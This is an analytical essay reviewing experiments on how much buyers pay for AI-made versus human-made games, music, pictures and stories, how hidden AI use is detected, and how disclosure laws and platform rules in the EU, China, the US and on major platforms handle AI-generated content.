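The most thorough test so far, *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), set up a market for computer games with 1,025 people. Some participants designed games by improving a plain black-and-white one, like Tetris or Pong, through three rounds of messages to an AI coding agent. They included 180 people with creative jobs, such as game developers and graphic designers. For the rival games, an AI wrote a single message to the same agent, with no human input and no chance to try the result. Buyers then stated the most they would pay, up to $1, to play the new game for at least a minute instead of the plain one.

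In the first of the three studies, buyers would pay an average of 47 cents for games designed by AI and 37 cents for games designed by people. They would pay more for professionals' games than for amateurs', but still less than for the AI's. Buyers also found the AI's games more fun, more polished and more creative.

The labels made hardly any difference. The AI's games fetched 6.8 cents more than the human ones without labels and 6.0 cents more with them. Buyers had noticed the labels, because they could later say whether a human or an AI had designed a game 92.8% of the time. Without labels, they could not tell which games were the AI's, and thought AI and human games equally likely to have a human designer.

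The reported significance test implies a margin of error of about six cents in either direction. The data are therefore consistent with a five-cent premium for human-designed games, around 14% of their price, even though the AI's games came out slightly ahead in the study.

Conlon and Schwardmann also tested whether buyers cared about the designer's income. In their third study, some buyers learned that their payment would go to the game's designer, and others learned that it wouldn't affect what the designer earned. The two groups did not differ. Before they saw the AI's ideas, amateur designers predicted that their games would fetch 9 cents more than the AI's, and professional designers predicted 17 cents more.

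### Songs and pictures

The clearest evidence that an AI label lowers what people will pay comes from music. In *When Music is Made by AI*, Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026) ran three studies with German-speaking participants. The last, in 2024, involved 1,248 regular listeners of pop and electronic dance music. Some heard human songs and others heard AI songs, and only some were told which. Those who weren't told slightly preferred the AI songs and valued them as highly as the human songs. Disclosure reduced both how much listeners liked the AI songs and what they would pay to hear them. In a summary for the website ProMarket, Friedrichsen and colleagues write that pop listeners account for most of the effect.

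An earlier experiment with 425 people used only electronic dance music. Listeners who knew that AI had made a song or playlist rated it no worse than those who didn't. This held whether or not the songs had vocals, so the sound of a human voice can't by itself explain why pop is different. My guess is that pop fans are used to following singers and hearing songs as part of a singer's life, while dance music listeners often hear anonymous tracks in a mix.

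I'm a little cautious about the pop result because the summary gives the direction of the effect but leaves out its size and whether listeners paid with real money.

Pictures seem to resemble games more than pop music. *Valuing AI Art* (Lane, Pickard and Walker, 2024) first selected images that viewers couldn't reliably identify as human or AI work, then compared bids for them in laboratory auctions. The paper's title includes the phrase "consumer indifference between human and AI production".

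*Valuing AI Art* (2026) describes a larger test that the same team, now with Timo Heinrich, planned for the summer of 2026. In it, 1,068 members of the public would bid for art prints or for mugs with a haiku on them. Each bidder would have £12 to spend, and the highest of four bidders would win the item and pay the second-highest bid, so bidders would again have reason to bid what the item was worth to them. Despite the earlier indifference, the researchers predicted lower bids for AI work on both the prints and the mugs. Judging by how much bids varied in the laboratory, the experiment was large enough to detect a difference of about 58p. The working paper went online in July, but Hamburg University of Technology's notice, *A Silver Lining?* (2026), doesn't summarise the findings.

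### What people say they would pay

Surveys give a very different impression. In the one by Sultana and colleagues, 72.9% said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI work. The question was a hypothetical yes or no with no price named, and respondents answered it after seeing works with visible signs of effort. In a survey of American consumers by the consultancy Baringa, about three in four wanted to know whether AI had created what they were watching or reading, and 53% said they'd be uncomfortable with content that AI had only helped people make.

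Abel and Johnson asked the same readers who had just made offers for the story's ending whether their offers would have been different if the other kind of author, human or AI, had written it. The share who favoured human writing fell to 36.6%, while 61.9% said it would have made no difference and 1.5% would have paid more for AI. Among those who favoured human writing, the most common reasons were that it was more meaningful (81.1%), that they cared about writers' livelihoods (63.9%), and that they had ethical or environmental objections to AI (32.5%).

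Their behaviour only partly matched their opinions. Those who said they valued human writing more rated the story half a standard deviation lower when they thought ChatGPT wrote it, and they spent slightly less time on it. Yet they offered almost the same amount for the ending under either label. This is the best evidence of a gap between what people say and what they pay, because it comes from the same people, about the same story, within a few minutes. But there were only about 240 of them, so a modest difference could have gone undetected.

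I think survey answers are still informative, even when they don't match how people behave in experiments. Some of the gap must arise because people can tell a researcher they support human artists without paying anything. But a person asked about "human-made creative work" probably thinks of a favourite band or novelist and answers honestly. An experiment that offers the same person a one-minute version of Tetris tests their response to a different kind of work.

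### From the laboratory to the shop

The largest weakness of the payment experiments is that buyers had no connection with the makers. The human designers in Conlon and Schwardmann's market were anonymous. Abel and Johnson named their author, Brown, and supplied a biography, but few of their readers can have known Brown's work. Neither experiment tests how a reader who has followed one novelist for ten years would respond. Conlon and Schwardmann doubt how far their results extend to superstar markets such as music and books, and suggest that familiarity between makers and buyers might bring out a preference that a label doesn't.

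The sums were also tiny, and it isn't obvious how that affected participants' choices. Supporting human designers on principle should be easier when it costs only three cents, but a buyer may feel that three cents help nobody, and might think quite differently about a £300 painting. The effect of privacy is also unclear. Nobody saw what participants chose, whereas guests see a painting on a wall and ask who made it.

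Participants also chose under different conditions from shoppers, so real labels might cost AI sellers more than the experiments suggest. Abel and Johnson's readers were already halfway through the story and wanted to know how it ended. Their experiment provides little evidence about someone who sees the label in a shop and can skip the book without reading a word. Shoppers also compare works side by side, and the pictures in *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* gained the most from a human label when shown beside AI-labelled ones.

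In the games market, the same AI coding agent produced every game, and the "human" games were labelled as designed by another participant working with an AI. Buyers were therefore comparing a person who used AI with an AI that worked alone. Readers in Raj and colleagues' experiments penalised these two equally. If game buyers respond the same way, we should expect the result Conlon and Schwardmann found, even if those buyers would pay a great deal more for a game that somebody coded by hand. The experiment is good evidence that buyers don't pay extra for a human to direct the AI, but it didn't test whether they would pay extra for a game made without AI.

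That may be the more useful finding for a seller who uses AI, though. Many human creators now use some AI, and the premium for a little human direction appears to be small.

Experiments with older models are still informative. Readers of the GPT-4 story saw the same text whatever the label, so the quality of the writing can't explain the difference between the groups. But the label may have a smaller effect on better writing, because readers who enjoy a story have fewer faults to blame on the AI. The music experiments date from 2024, and AI songs may have improved enough since then to change the result for pop.

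### Is the aversion fading?

If people are getting used to AI work, retained value will rise and sellers will have less reason to hide their use of AI. Zehnle and colleagues found that the negative effect has shrunk over time. In Baringa's survey, the share of consumers who want to know about AI use fell from 81% in 2024 to around 75%, and the share who want visible labels showing how much AI was used in a piece of content fell from 69% to 57%.

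Raj and colleagues found no decline in the penalty for AI labels between March 2023 and June 2024, though sixteen months may be too short to see a trend. Michigan Ross describes the future of the penalty as an open question. Aversion to AI music started low and then seems to have grown. Friedrichsen and colleagues surveyed 2,000 people about AI music in 2018 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and most weren't averse to it. By 2024, when an AI song had entered the German charts, labels were reducing what listeners would pay. People may have been relaxed about AI music earlier because they had never heard any.

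The 2026 payment experiment found that labels had no effect on demand for games, but games differ from stories and songs in too many ways for a comparison with the other payment experiments to show a trend. To settle the matter, someone would have to run the same payment experiment on the same kind of work several years apart, which nobody seems to have done. I think the effect of labels will likely decline slowly for most anonymous work. For novels and other work with a named author, scandals such as the ones over *Shy Girl* and Orélien's novel could increase it instead.

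### Where people pay for a person

Here is what the label did to payment in each experiment.

| Work | Study | What buyers could spend | Effect of the AI label on payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending of a short story | Abel and Johnson | Up to 50 cents, or six minutes of work | 0.2 cents less, out of about 18; not significant |
| One-minute computer games | Conlon and Schwardmann | Up to $1 | AI's lead over human games fell from 6.8 to 6.0 cents; not significant |
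| Pictures by unknown makers | Lane and colleagues | Bids in an auction | Indifference |
| Pop songs | Friedrichsen and colleagues | Payment to listen to a song | Lower |
| Electronic dance songs | Friedrichsen and colleagues | Payment to listen to a song | Little of the overall fall came from these listeners |

Of the kinds of work covered here, only pop music shows a clear premium for human work, and even there it is uncertain whether participants spent real money. In one experiment, Raj and colleagues let 864 readers give up a 10-cent bonus to read another piece by the same kind of author, and the AI label made no significant difference to their choices. But the label also didn't significantly lower ratings in that experiment's baseline condition, so the result adds little.

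These experiments test work by people the buyer doesn't know, and such work seems to lose very little value to buyers when they learn that AI made it. I estimate that its retained value is above 0.85, and probably close to 1. None of the experiments covers a memoir, a newspaper investigation, a consultant's report or a new album by a famous singer.

At that level, the sellers in Wu and colleagues' example would disclose. If real sellers of anonymous AI work still don't, one reason may be that they believe the surveys. Another may be that an agent, editor or shop often decides whether a work reaches buyers at all. The agents and publishers who broke off contact when Stoffel mentioned AI hadn't asked readers what they would pay.

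## How hidden AI use is found out and what discovery costs

Buyers can't mark a work down for AI use that they never learn about. Wu and colleagues' model combines every way of learning about it into a single detection rate, but the odds vary widely by method. Buyers who judge by looking or listening do little better than chance. The best software for detecting AI text rarely makes a mistake, but someone has to run it.

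### Looking and listening

In 2024 the writer of the blog Astral Codex Ten posted 50 pictures, 24 by human artists and 26 by AI, and asked readers which were which. *Beauty Is Human* reanalyzes the answers from all 11,123 participants. The median score was 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Readers mistook AI pictures for human work 42% of the time and human pictures for AI work 37% of the time. A buyer's hunch that a picture "looks like AI" is therefore weak evidence. Even readers who called art their job or greatest passion averaged only 67%. The blog's audience doesn't seem unusual, since *But Can You Draw It Live?* (Shen, Carrera and colleagues, 2026) cites an online experiment in which 12,500 participants got about 62% right.

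Readers also named their favourite picture, and 9,152 of them had judged whether a human or AI made it. They were 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human when it was their favourite, after adjusting for how readily each person answers "human" and how human each picture looks to everyone. The gap was almost the same for AI-made and human-made favourites, and it appeared for all 50 pictures. Well-liked AI work therefore tends to pass as human, and the buyers who like a piece best are the least likely to question it.

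Disliking AI art does little to stop people from mistaking it for human work. Among readers with the lowest opinion of it, 47% chose an AI picture as their favourite, and 80% of those believed that a person had made it. These readers had the best overall score of any opinion group, at 64%, so they weren't careless. They were fooled partly because the AI pictures they chose also looked human to more than half of the other readers. A seller's customers who would object most strongly to AI art may therefore buy it happily.

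It is unclear whether people take their enjoyment of a picture as a sign that a person made it, or enjoy it more because they already believe a person made it. Only in the second case does discovering that AI made it take away part of what the buyer enjoyed. The test can't settle the question because readers named their favourites after judging all the pictures.

*Beauty Is Human* includes a poetry experiment by Porter and Machery in which 230 people rated each of ten poems before judging whether a person or AI wrote it. Five were by poets such as Shakespeare and Emily Dickinson, and ChatGPT wrote the other five in the style of other poets. Participants got 47% right, slightly worse than chance, because they credited the AI poems to people more often (61%) than the human ones (55%). Each extra point on a seven-point quality scale made them 11.5 percentage points more likely to judge a poem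 human. But the AI poems had the higher average rating, 5.30 against 4.18, so in this set a higher rating was a sign of AI.

Listeners have similar trouble with songs. In *Echoes of Humanity*, Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) played pairs of songs to 308 people. Each pair had one human song and one made with the AI music generator Suno, which a user had shared on Reddit. Listeners identified the AI song 53% of the time when the songs were paired at random, which is no better than chance, and 66% of the time when the two songs closely resembled each other. Similarity presumably makes it easier to hear what is odd about one of the songs, but streaming services don't supply a similar human song for comparison.

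Those percentages overstate how well listeners did, because they leave out everyone who answered "both", "neither" or "can't tell". If those answers are counted as wrong, only about a third of all answers were right. Listeners who had played an instrument for more than ten years did better, as did those who knew about AI music, while older listeners did worse.

A much more famous figure comes from the streaming service Deezer (2025), which announced that 97% of 9,000 people in eight countries had "failed" to tell AI music from human music. According to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025), they heard three rock clips, two made by AI and one from a 1970 album by the band Juicy Lucy. Deezer doesn't define failure. If it means getting at least one clip wrong, people guessing at random would fail 87.5% of the time, and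 97% is less startling than it sounds. Deezer also promotes its own detection software, so it benefits if people believe they can't identify AI music by ear.

### What software catches

Software now detects AI-written text very well. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, ran detectors on more than 36,000 documents, including news, fiction and student essays. Pangram 4.1, a specialised detector, and Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose Google model given a simple prompt, each caught 97% of the texts written entirely by AI. Of 9,687 texts written by people, Pangram wrongly flagged none and Gemini flagged one. One of the researchers works for Pangram, although the finding that a general-purpose model can match its product hardly helps the company.

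Smaller tests have had similar results. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and its rival GPTZero made no errors on 200 human and 200 AI texts, though with only 200 human texts, the true false-accusation rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

A detector's false positive rate matters because most of the writers it flags could be innocent even when it is fairly accurate. Suppose a literary agent receives 1,000 manuscripts, 100 of them written by AI, and uses a detector that catches 97% of AI text. It will flag 97 of the AI manuscripts. If it wrongly flags one human text in 10,000, it will probably flag no human authors. If it wrongly flags 5%, it will also flag 45 human authors, and nearly a third of its flags will be false.

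When Desai and colleagues tested several leading models on recent news articles, the models flagged between 0.5% and 5% of those that Pangram classified as human-written. Some of the flagged articles may have been AI work that Pangram missed, since nobody could confirm who wrote them. *Style as a Confound* (2026) found that false-accusation rates on the same non-native academic writing, all from before ChatGPT, ranged from under 1% to nearly 100% depending on the detector, so an accusation based on a detector means very little unless the accuser names which one.

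Mixed work is harder to judge than work that is wholly human or wholly AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested the detectors GPTZero and Pangram on essays written before ChatGPT. Both rarely labeled these essays "AI", but GPTZero's error rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" and less confident verdicts also counted as errors, and Pangram's rose sharply when "mixed" verdicts did.

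Detection is likely to hurt writers who use AI only for light editing. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) tested human writing to which a language model had made extremely minor edits. The Pangram version of the time flagged 43% of the samples as AI text, and GPTZero flagged 65%. Both companies have since updated their detectors, and Pangram now calls a text AI-assisted only once the editing passes a threshold. Two good detectors can still disagree about where that threshold belongs. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that when GPTZero checked 500 articles that an older Pangram had labelled as AI, it judged 108 of them to be human.

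Checking text is also cheap. At list prices, Pangram would check an 80,000-word novel for $40, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which did about as well, would do it for roughly $3. In Cao's terms, reliability is close to 1 and a check costs very little, so an editor who cares at all about human authorship has good reason to check every manuscript. A 97% detection rate would also exceed the 87% at which hiding AI use stops being worthwhile in the worked example from Wu and colleagues' model. But that comparison assumes every work is checked. The self-published novels that Chakrabarty and colleagues analysed were on open sale, where ordinary readers browsed without a detector.

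Hidden AI text can also come to light years later. Desai and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, correctly identified who wrote a text's prose 55% of the time, against 94% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in late 2026. The newer model can be used to check a novel published in 2024 with undisclosed AI text. When the literary magazine Granta asked Claude in May 2026 whether AI had written a story in a prize competition, many people mocked the magazine. Desai and colleagues argue that Granta asked only a few months too early. The story's author faced no finding of misconduct and won the Commonwealth Short Story Prize.

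Image detectors lag behind. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Shen et al., 2026) tested ten detectors on 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated as evidence for false claims, along with 638 genuine photographs. All ten did worse than their own averages on eight other tests. For 37% of the AI images, at least three-quarters of the detectors labelled the image real. Fake news photographs are a different problem from book covers or stock illustrations, but the paper also cites another test in which even the best detector misjudged 13% of images and people misjudged 38.7%.

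Detectors of AI-made music can be very accurate on tracks like those in their training data but much less reliable on others. *MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 detectors on human tracks and the output of ten music generators. The five best, all research models, were at least 99.5% accurate on tracks like those they were trained on. It then ran the research detectors on 8,672 human tracks uploaded before 2010, from a collection outside their training data. AST, one of the five, labeled 20% of these tracks AI-made, and most of the others labeled more than 40% AI-made. A method published by Deezer, which looks for regular peaks that generators leave in the sound, mislabeled only about 6%, but it missed many tracks from generators it hadn't encountered before.

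| Who or what judged | Material | AI work caught | Human work wrongly called AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog readers (*Beauty Is Human*) | Pictures | 58% | 37% |
| Participants (*Beauty Is Human*) | Poems | 39% | 45% |
| Pangram 4.1 (Desai and colleagues) | Text | 97% | 0 of 9,687 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Desai and colleagues) | Text | 97% | 1 of 9,687 |
| Ircam Amplify, commercial (Liu and colleagues) | Music | 71% | About 2% |
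| Resemble AI, commercial (Liu and colleagues) | Music | About 65% | 71% |
| AST, research model (Liu and colleagues) | Music | About 99% | Under 1%; 20% on unfamiliar tracks |

An independent musician whose recordings sound unlike a detector's training data is thus much more likely than a novelist to be falsely accused of using AI.

### Mistakes, colleagues and output

Errors in a work seem to be firmer evidence of AI use than a general impression. In the Chinese online art community that Shen and colleagues studied, accusers pointed to extra fingers, contradictory lighting, and a braided chain that ended abruptly where it met a string of beads. Liu and colleagues found AI piano passages with more than ten notes sounding at once, and wind parts that left the player nowhere to breathe.

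But human artists also draw bad hands, and a composer working on a computer can write a chord that no pianist could play. In the 50-picture test, readers who mainly looked for small errors scored 62%, about one point above the average. Invented citations are much better evidence of a fault because anyone can look them up, as readers of Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth* could. They don't prove that AI wrote the surrounding prose, since careless authors can paste a chatbot's references into a book they wrote themselves.

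Colleagues who watched a work being made can supply prompts, drafts and emails, so they don't have to guess from the finished piece. A resentful colleague may still exaggerate, or leave out how much a person rewrote. The authors who complained to Wired about AI tools at large publishers stayed anonymous, which protected them but left outsiders unable to check their claims. The risk of a leak should grow with the number of people who know, so it should be higher for a games studio than for a novelist working alone.

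Clients can also ask. When the freelancers surveyed by Hwang and colleagues disclosed AI use, it was usually because a client had asked. They expected that a client who objected might end the contract or demand a refund. Asking takes little effort and will reveal AI use by freelancers who keep quiet but don't lie.

A seller's high output is circumstantial evidence of AI use. Coral Hart has published 370 romances under 21 pen names since 2025, an average of nearly 18 per name. A loyal reader might notice that pace, but only the shop that pays the royalties is likely to know which names belong to the same author. High output can also mislead, because several ghostwriters may share a name and a publisher may release an old backlist all at once.

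The volume of AI uploads matters most because it gives platforms a reason to check. Deezer said in November 2025 that it was receiving over 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, 34% of all new uploads, which it identified with its own detector. These tracks drew only about 0.5% of streams, and Deezer judged up to 70% of those streams to be fraudulent. A platform that pays royalties on fake streams loses money every day, so it has more reason to look for AI tracks than a listener who loses three minutes on a song they dislike.

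### When the accusation is wrong

Members of the community that Shen and colleagues studied commission anime-style drawings from one another and expect artists to reject AI publicly. Neither software nor the platforms can settle disputes over AI use to their satisfaction, so they have invented the *AI duidu*, a drawing bet held on a livestream. The accuser and the artist each give an intermediary a stake, commonly two to three times the price of the commission. The artist then draws a new picture live, on a subject the accuser often reveals only once the stream has begun. Artists and experienced buyers vote on whether the artist used AI in the disputed work, and the winner takes the money.

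In one case, 157 of 202 voters decided against the artist. The vote shows what they believed, but no independent record shows how often such voters are wrong. Accusers win most of the bets. One interviewee guessed that only "maybe ten or twenty" artists had ever cleared themselves, while another suggested that artists whose work has no visible problems rarely face a challenge.

The drawing test is hard on innocent artists. Many people treat refusing to take part as a confession. One accused artist drew for four hours after a full day's work while viewers mocked the result, and another bet limited bathroom breaks to five minutes. Even a good performance may not clear an artist, because the test is best at catching people who can't draw. Someone who can draw the disputed picture by hand might still have used AI the first time to save effort.

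Artists who lose their bets face blacklists and lost commissions. One artist whose bet fell through reported online abuse to the police, who opened a case. Shen and colleagues found few ways for wrongly accused artists to recover their reputations. The novelist Kathryn O'Connor Mertens may be in a similar position.

Suspicion also affects artists whom nobody has accused. Interviewees described keeping archives of sketches and project files in case they had to defend themselves. A sudden change of style can also attract suspicion, which gives artists a reason not to experiment. This evidence comes from 17 interviews, only three with accused artists, in a community that opposes AI far more strongly than most buyers do.

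### Admitting it and being caught

People lose more trust when a third party exposes their AI use than when they disclose it themselves. Schilke and Reimann's experiments involved more than 5,000 people. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports that clients trusted graphic designers 20% less after the designers disclosed AI use, and students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that AI had helped with grading. Softer wording, such as saying that AI had only proofread the text, didn't prevent the loss. Ober gives no figure for the extra loss from third-party exposure. In The Conversation (2025), the researchers suggest that the threat of exposure can persuade people to disclose if organisations enforce their rules strictly.

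Being found out might do more damage than disclosing AI use because people resent the deceit, or because AI use seems more serious when someone had to uncover it. *AI-washing* (Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla, 2025) separated the effect of using AI from the effect of lying about it. The study asked 401 Americans to imagine choosing a health insurer that either said it used AI or said it didn't. Participants then imagined falling ill, receiving less cover than they had hoped for, and learning whether AI had calculated the amount. They rated the company on seven-point scales.

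| What the insurer said and did | Attitude to the company | Intention to renew |
|---|---|---|
| Said it used no AI, and used none | 3.39 | 3.06 |
| Said it used AI, and did | 2.49 | 2.04 |
| Said it used AI, but used none | 2.44 | 2.22 |
| Said it used no AI, but did | 2.12 | 1.95 |

Honest AI use lowered attitudes by 0.90 points compared with honest avoidance of AI, and hiding it lowered them by a further 0.37. For renewals, the drops were 1.02 points and a further 0.09. Most of the negative reaction was therefore to the AI use itself rather than to hiding it.

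Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla didn't directly test the difference between disclosed and hidden AI use. Judging by how much the answers varied, the extra loss in attitude from hiding it is barely distinguishable from chance, and the extra loss in renewals could easily be zero. Participants also didn't punish lying in itself, since the insurer that falsely claimed to use AI scored about the same as the one that truthfully said so.

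If those renewal scores carried over to creative markets, they would imply a trust factor (*k*) above 0.9 in Wu and colleagues' model, compared with 0.8 in the worked example, and hiding AI use would be profitable for more sellers. There is good reason to doubt that they do, because people who are ill and short of money have a particular grievance against software that sets their insurance cover, while an AI label on an anonymous story or game does its seller very little harm. When buyers barely mind the AI, deceit could account for most of any anger they feel. On the other hand, the insurer lied outright, while most sellers of AI pictures or novels just say nothing.

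Members of the Chinese art community, by contrast, worried mainly that artists would misrepresent the time and effort behind a drawing, and less about the technology itself, according to Shen and colleagues. But buyers in this community are paying for an artist's labour, so an artist who uses AI has already failed to deliver what they ordered. That makes it hard to say how much of their anger is about the concealment.

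Laboratory experiments also assume that the seller who deceived people is penalized later. But one accused artist said of such sanctions, "if he can open one new account he can open five." Some artists who lost a drawing bet deleted their accounts or hid their old posts, and others kept selling to customers who had never heard of the dispute.

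## Disclosure rules and proof of human authorship

In most creative markets, a seller who does not disclose AI use breaks no law. Legislators have mainly tried to prevent deception about real events, such as a fabricated speech by a politician. They have done much less for buyers who want to know whether a person wrote a novel. Some shops and streaming services have added their own rules, but these also leave a lot of AI work unlabelled. As a result, people who work without AI increasingly need a way to prove it.

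### What European law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act gives duties to providers, the companies that offer AI systems, such as OpenAI, and to deployers, the people and organisations that use those systems professionally, such as a publisher or a freelance illustrator. Someone who makes AI pictures for fun has no duty to label them, but according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, anyone who regularly earns money from them counts as a deployer.

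Providers must put a machine-readable mark on the text, images, audio and video their systems produce. Buyers don't see the mark, but a platform could use it to detect AI work if the mark survives copying and editing. Providers don't have to mark small corrections of grammar or lighting. The European Commission's (2026) guidelines on Article 50 also exempt AI translations, so a novel that a person wrote in Korean and a machine translated into English needs no mark.

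Deployers must tell their audience directly, but only about deepfakes and certain texts. A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered image, recording or video that resembles real people, places, objects or events and could pass as authentic. The Commission interprets resemblance broadly, so an invented person who could plausibly exist counts, but a dragon does not. A photorealistic stock picture of two imaginary nurses might therefore need a label, depending on whether its audience expects a real photograph. If the deepfake is part of an obviously artistic or fictional work, the deployer still has to disclose it, but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

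AI text needs a label only if someone publishes it to inform the public about a matter of public interest, such as politics, health or science. Even then, the publisher can omit the label if a competent person has reviewed the substance, including the facts, and a person or company takes legal responsibility for publishing it. A spellcheck or quick approval doesn't count as a review, and the exemption lapses if AI makes substantive changes afterward.

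Here is how the Commission's examples apply to work that people sell:

| AI-made work | Must the audience be told? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Fantasy novel | No | It doesn't inform the public |
| Product description with no health, safety or sustainability claims | No | Same reason |
| Consultant's advice to one client | No | Nobody has published it |
| Newspaper article that an editor has properly checked | No | Human review and editorial responsibility |
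| Self-published book on climate change that no competent person reviewed | Yes | Public interest, no review |
| Audiobook voices for fictional characters | No, unless they mislead listeners about who is narrating | Not a deepfake |
| Advert that makes the product look better than it is | Yes | Deepfake |
| Film with a digital copy of a dead actor | Yes, discreetly | Deepfake in an artistic work |
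| Song in the individual style of an existing artist | Yes, discreetly | Deepfake in an artistic work |

A newspaper can therefore publish articles written entirely by AI without telling readers, as long as its editors do their job. This rule makes sense if the aim is accuracy, but it doesn't protect subscribers who believe they are paying for a reporter's own work.

The rules for music are less clear. Friedrichsen and colleagues write that AI can produce a song's lyrics or backing without a label if a person keeps final oversight. But the exemption for human review covers only text, so a recording can avoid a label only if it isn't a deepfake. An original song with a realistic AI voice might count as one, because the voice could plausibly belong to a real singer, and the Commission's examples don't settle the question.

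Article 50 of the EU AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to begin marking their output. Deployers got no extension, but they don't have to label anything made before 2 August, so most AI books and pictures already on sale can stay unlabelled.

Breaches can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small mid-cap companies. National authorities do most of the enforcing, and some have barely started. *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes Poland's AI office, which opened on 28 October, as the first national enforcement body in the EU, and says officials are still writing the common technical standards for the marks.

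### China puts the label on at the source

China's rules took effect on 1 September 2025 and require visible labels on much more AI work. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) require AI services to put a visible label on what they generate and a hidden one in the file's metadata. If users can download or copy the output, the exported file must carry the visible label too. According to Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025), text copied from Qingyan, a Zhipu AI chatbot, now carries a disclaimer.

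According to AGORA's summary of the *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, platforms must also verify, display and preserve labels, and the rules ban tampering with them. A short story written by a chatbot should therefore still be labelled when it reaches a Chinese website, whereas in Europe the deployer could publish it without a visible label.

The labeling system is weakest when content moves from the AI service to the platform. Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025) explains that the duties fall on internet services. Someone who retypes a chatbot's story or photographs a printed picture removes the hidden label. Creators on the art platform that Du and colleagues studied evaded a similar check. A ban on tampering makes evasion riskier but no easier to detect.

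### American states and the Copyright Office

American states have passed narrower laws. New York's law on synthetic performers, signed in December 2025, requires advertisers to disclose AI-generated performers that look like real humans. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one, which are small sums for a national brand. The law exempts adverts for films, television programmes and games in which the same synthetic performer appears.

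California's AI Transparency Act resembles the European duty on providers. Companies that run large image, audio and video generators must embed a hidden disclosure in the output and let users add a visible one. The law doesn't cover text, so it wouldn't help a reader who suspects that AI wrote a novel.

American authors who register a copyright, however, must exclude AI-generated text from the application if there is more than a trifling amount of it, according to the Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ*. An author who wants to hide this much AI use therefore has to disclose it to the Copyright Office, file a misleading application, or publish without registering.

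### What shops and platforms ask

Steam, the dominant online shop for PC games, asks developers about generative AI before they can list a game. *Steam Quietly Changed Its Generative AI Disclosure Requirements for Developers* (Zimmer, 2026) reports that Steam narrowed the question in January 2026. Developers no longer have to mention tools that only speed up their work, which presumably include coding assistants. They must still declare art, sound and other content made entirely by AI, content that AI generates during play, and AI-made marketing material. Players can therefore learn that AI made a game's scenery but not that it wrote most of the code. Zimmer's phrase "in their entirety" also leaves room for a developer not to declare an AI picture that an artist has touched up.

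Amazon asks authors who use its self-publishing service to declare AI-generated text, images and translations. It doesn't ask about AI assistance, and it doesn't publish the answers. No novel in Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample included a statement for readers on whether AI was used. If authors answer truthfully, Amazon knows how much undisclosed AI fiction it sells.

Streaming services range from relaxed to strict in their treatment of AI music. Cao reports that Spotify, like YouTube, says responsible disclosure won't lower a work's ranking. In June 2025, the French service Deezer began using its own detector to tag albums that contain AI-generated tracks, and it keeps those tracks out of its recommendations. Bandcamp, where listeners buy music directly from artists, announced in January 2026 that it would no longer allow music made wholly or substantially by AI.

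| Platform | What the seller must declare | Do buyers find out? | What happens to AI work that is declared or detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | AI-made content in the game and its marketing | Yes | It stays on sale |
| Amazon's self-publishing service | AI-generated text, images and translations | No | It stays on sale |
| YouTube | Realistic AI-made or AI-altered video | Yes | It keeps its audience and earnings |
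| Spotify | Nothing, though artists can add AI credits | If the artist adds them | It keeps its ranking |
| Deezer | Nothing, because Deezer uses its own detector | Yes | It loses recommendations |
| Bandcamp | AI music is banned | They shouldn't encounter any | Bandcamp removes it |

Penalties for hiding AI use are vaguer. YouTube can remove videos, or cut off the earnings of creators who repeatedly fail to disclose. Bandcamp reserves the right to remove music on suspicion alone, which is worrying for musicians because detectors often mislabel unfamiliar human recordings. Deezer doesn't need a penalty for nondisclosure because it doesn't ask uploaders whether they used AI. But tracks it identifies as AI lose recommendations, which lowers what they can earn even if their listeners don't mind AI, so uploaders have more reason to evade detection on Deezer than on Spotify.

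### Why human sellers need proof

These rules do little for an illustrator who draws by hand, because an unlabelled picture could also come from someone who used AI and lawfully did not disclose it.

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof showed how this kind of doubt can drive good products out of a market. Akerlof's example was used cars, but pictures work just as well. Suppose buyers would pay $10 for a picture they know a person drew and $6 for one they know AI made. A human illustrator needs $7 to cover the cost of making one. If nothing is labelled and a fifth of the pictures are human, a buyer who can't tell them apart will pay the average value:

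0.2 × $10 + 0.8 × $6 = $6.80

The illustrator loses 20 cents on every picture and eventually quits. Once all the human illustrators have left, the price falls to $6. Buyers who would have paid $10 for a human drawing that cost $7 to make can no longer find one. The AI sellers lose as well, because the human work had raised their price by 80 cents.

Human illustrators can cover their costs only if people made at least a quarter of the unlabelled pictures, because the average reaches $7 at that share. In practice their costs differ, so they leave one by one, and each departure lowers the price a little for the rest. An illustrator who could manage on $6.50 may stay at first but be forced out later.

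### What a certificate can cost

Now suppose illustrators can buy a certificate that convinces their customers. A certified picture sells for $10, which leaves $3 after the cost of making it. Illustrators can stay in business as long as the certificate costs less than $3 per picture.

The certificate has to be cheaper to be worth buying when human work is common. If humans make half of the unlabelled pictures, every unlabelled picture sells for $8, and a human illustrator makes $1 on each without a certificate. The illustrator would gain from buying a certificate only if it cost less than $2.

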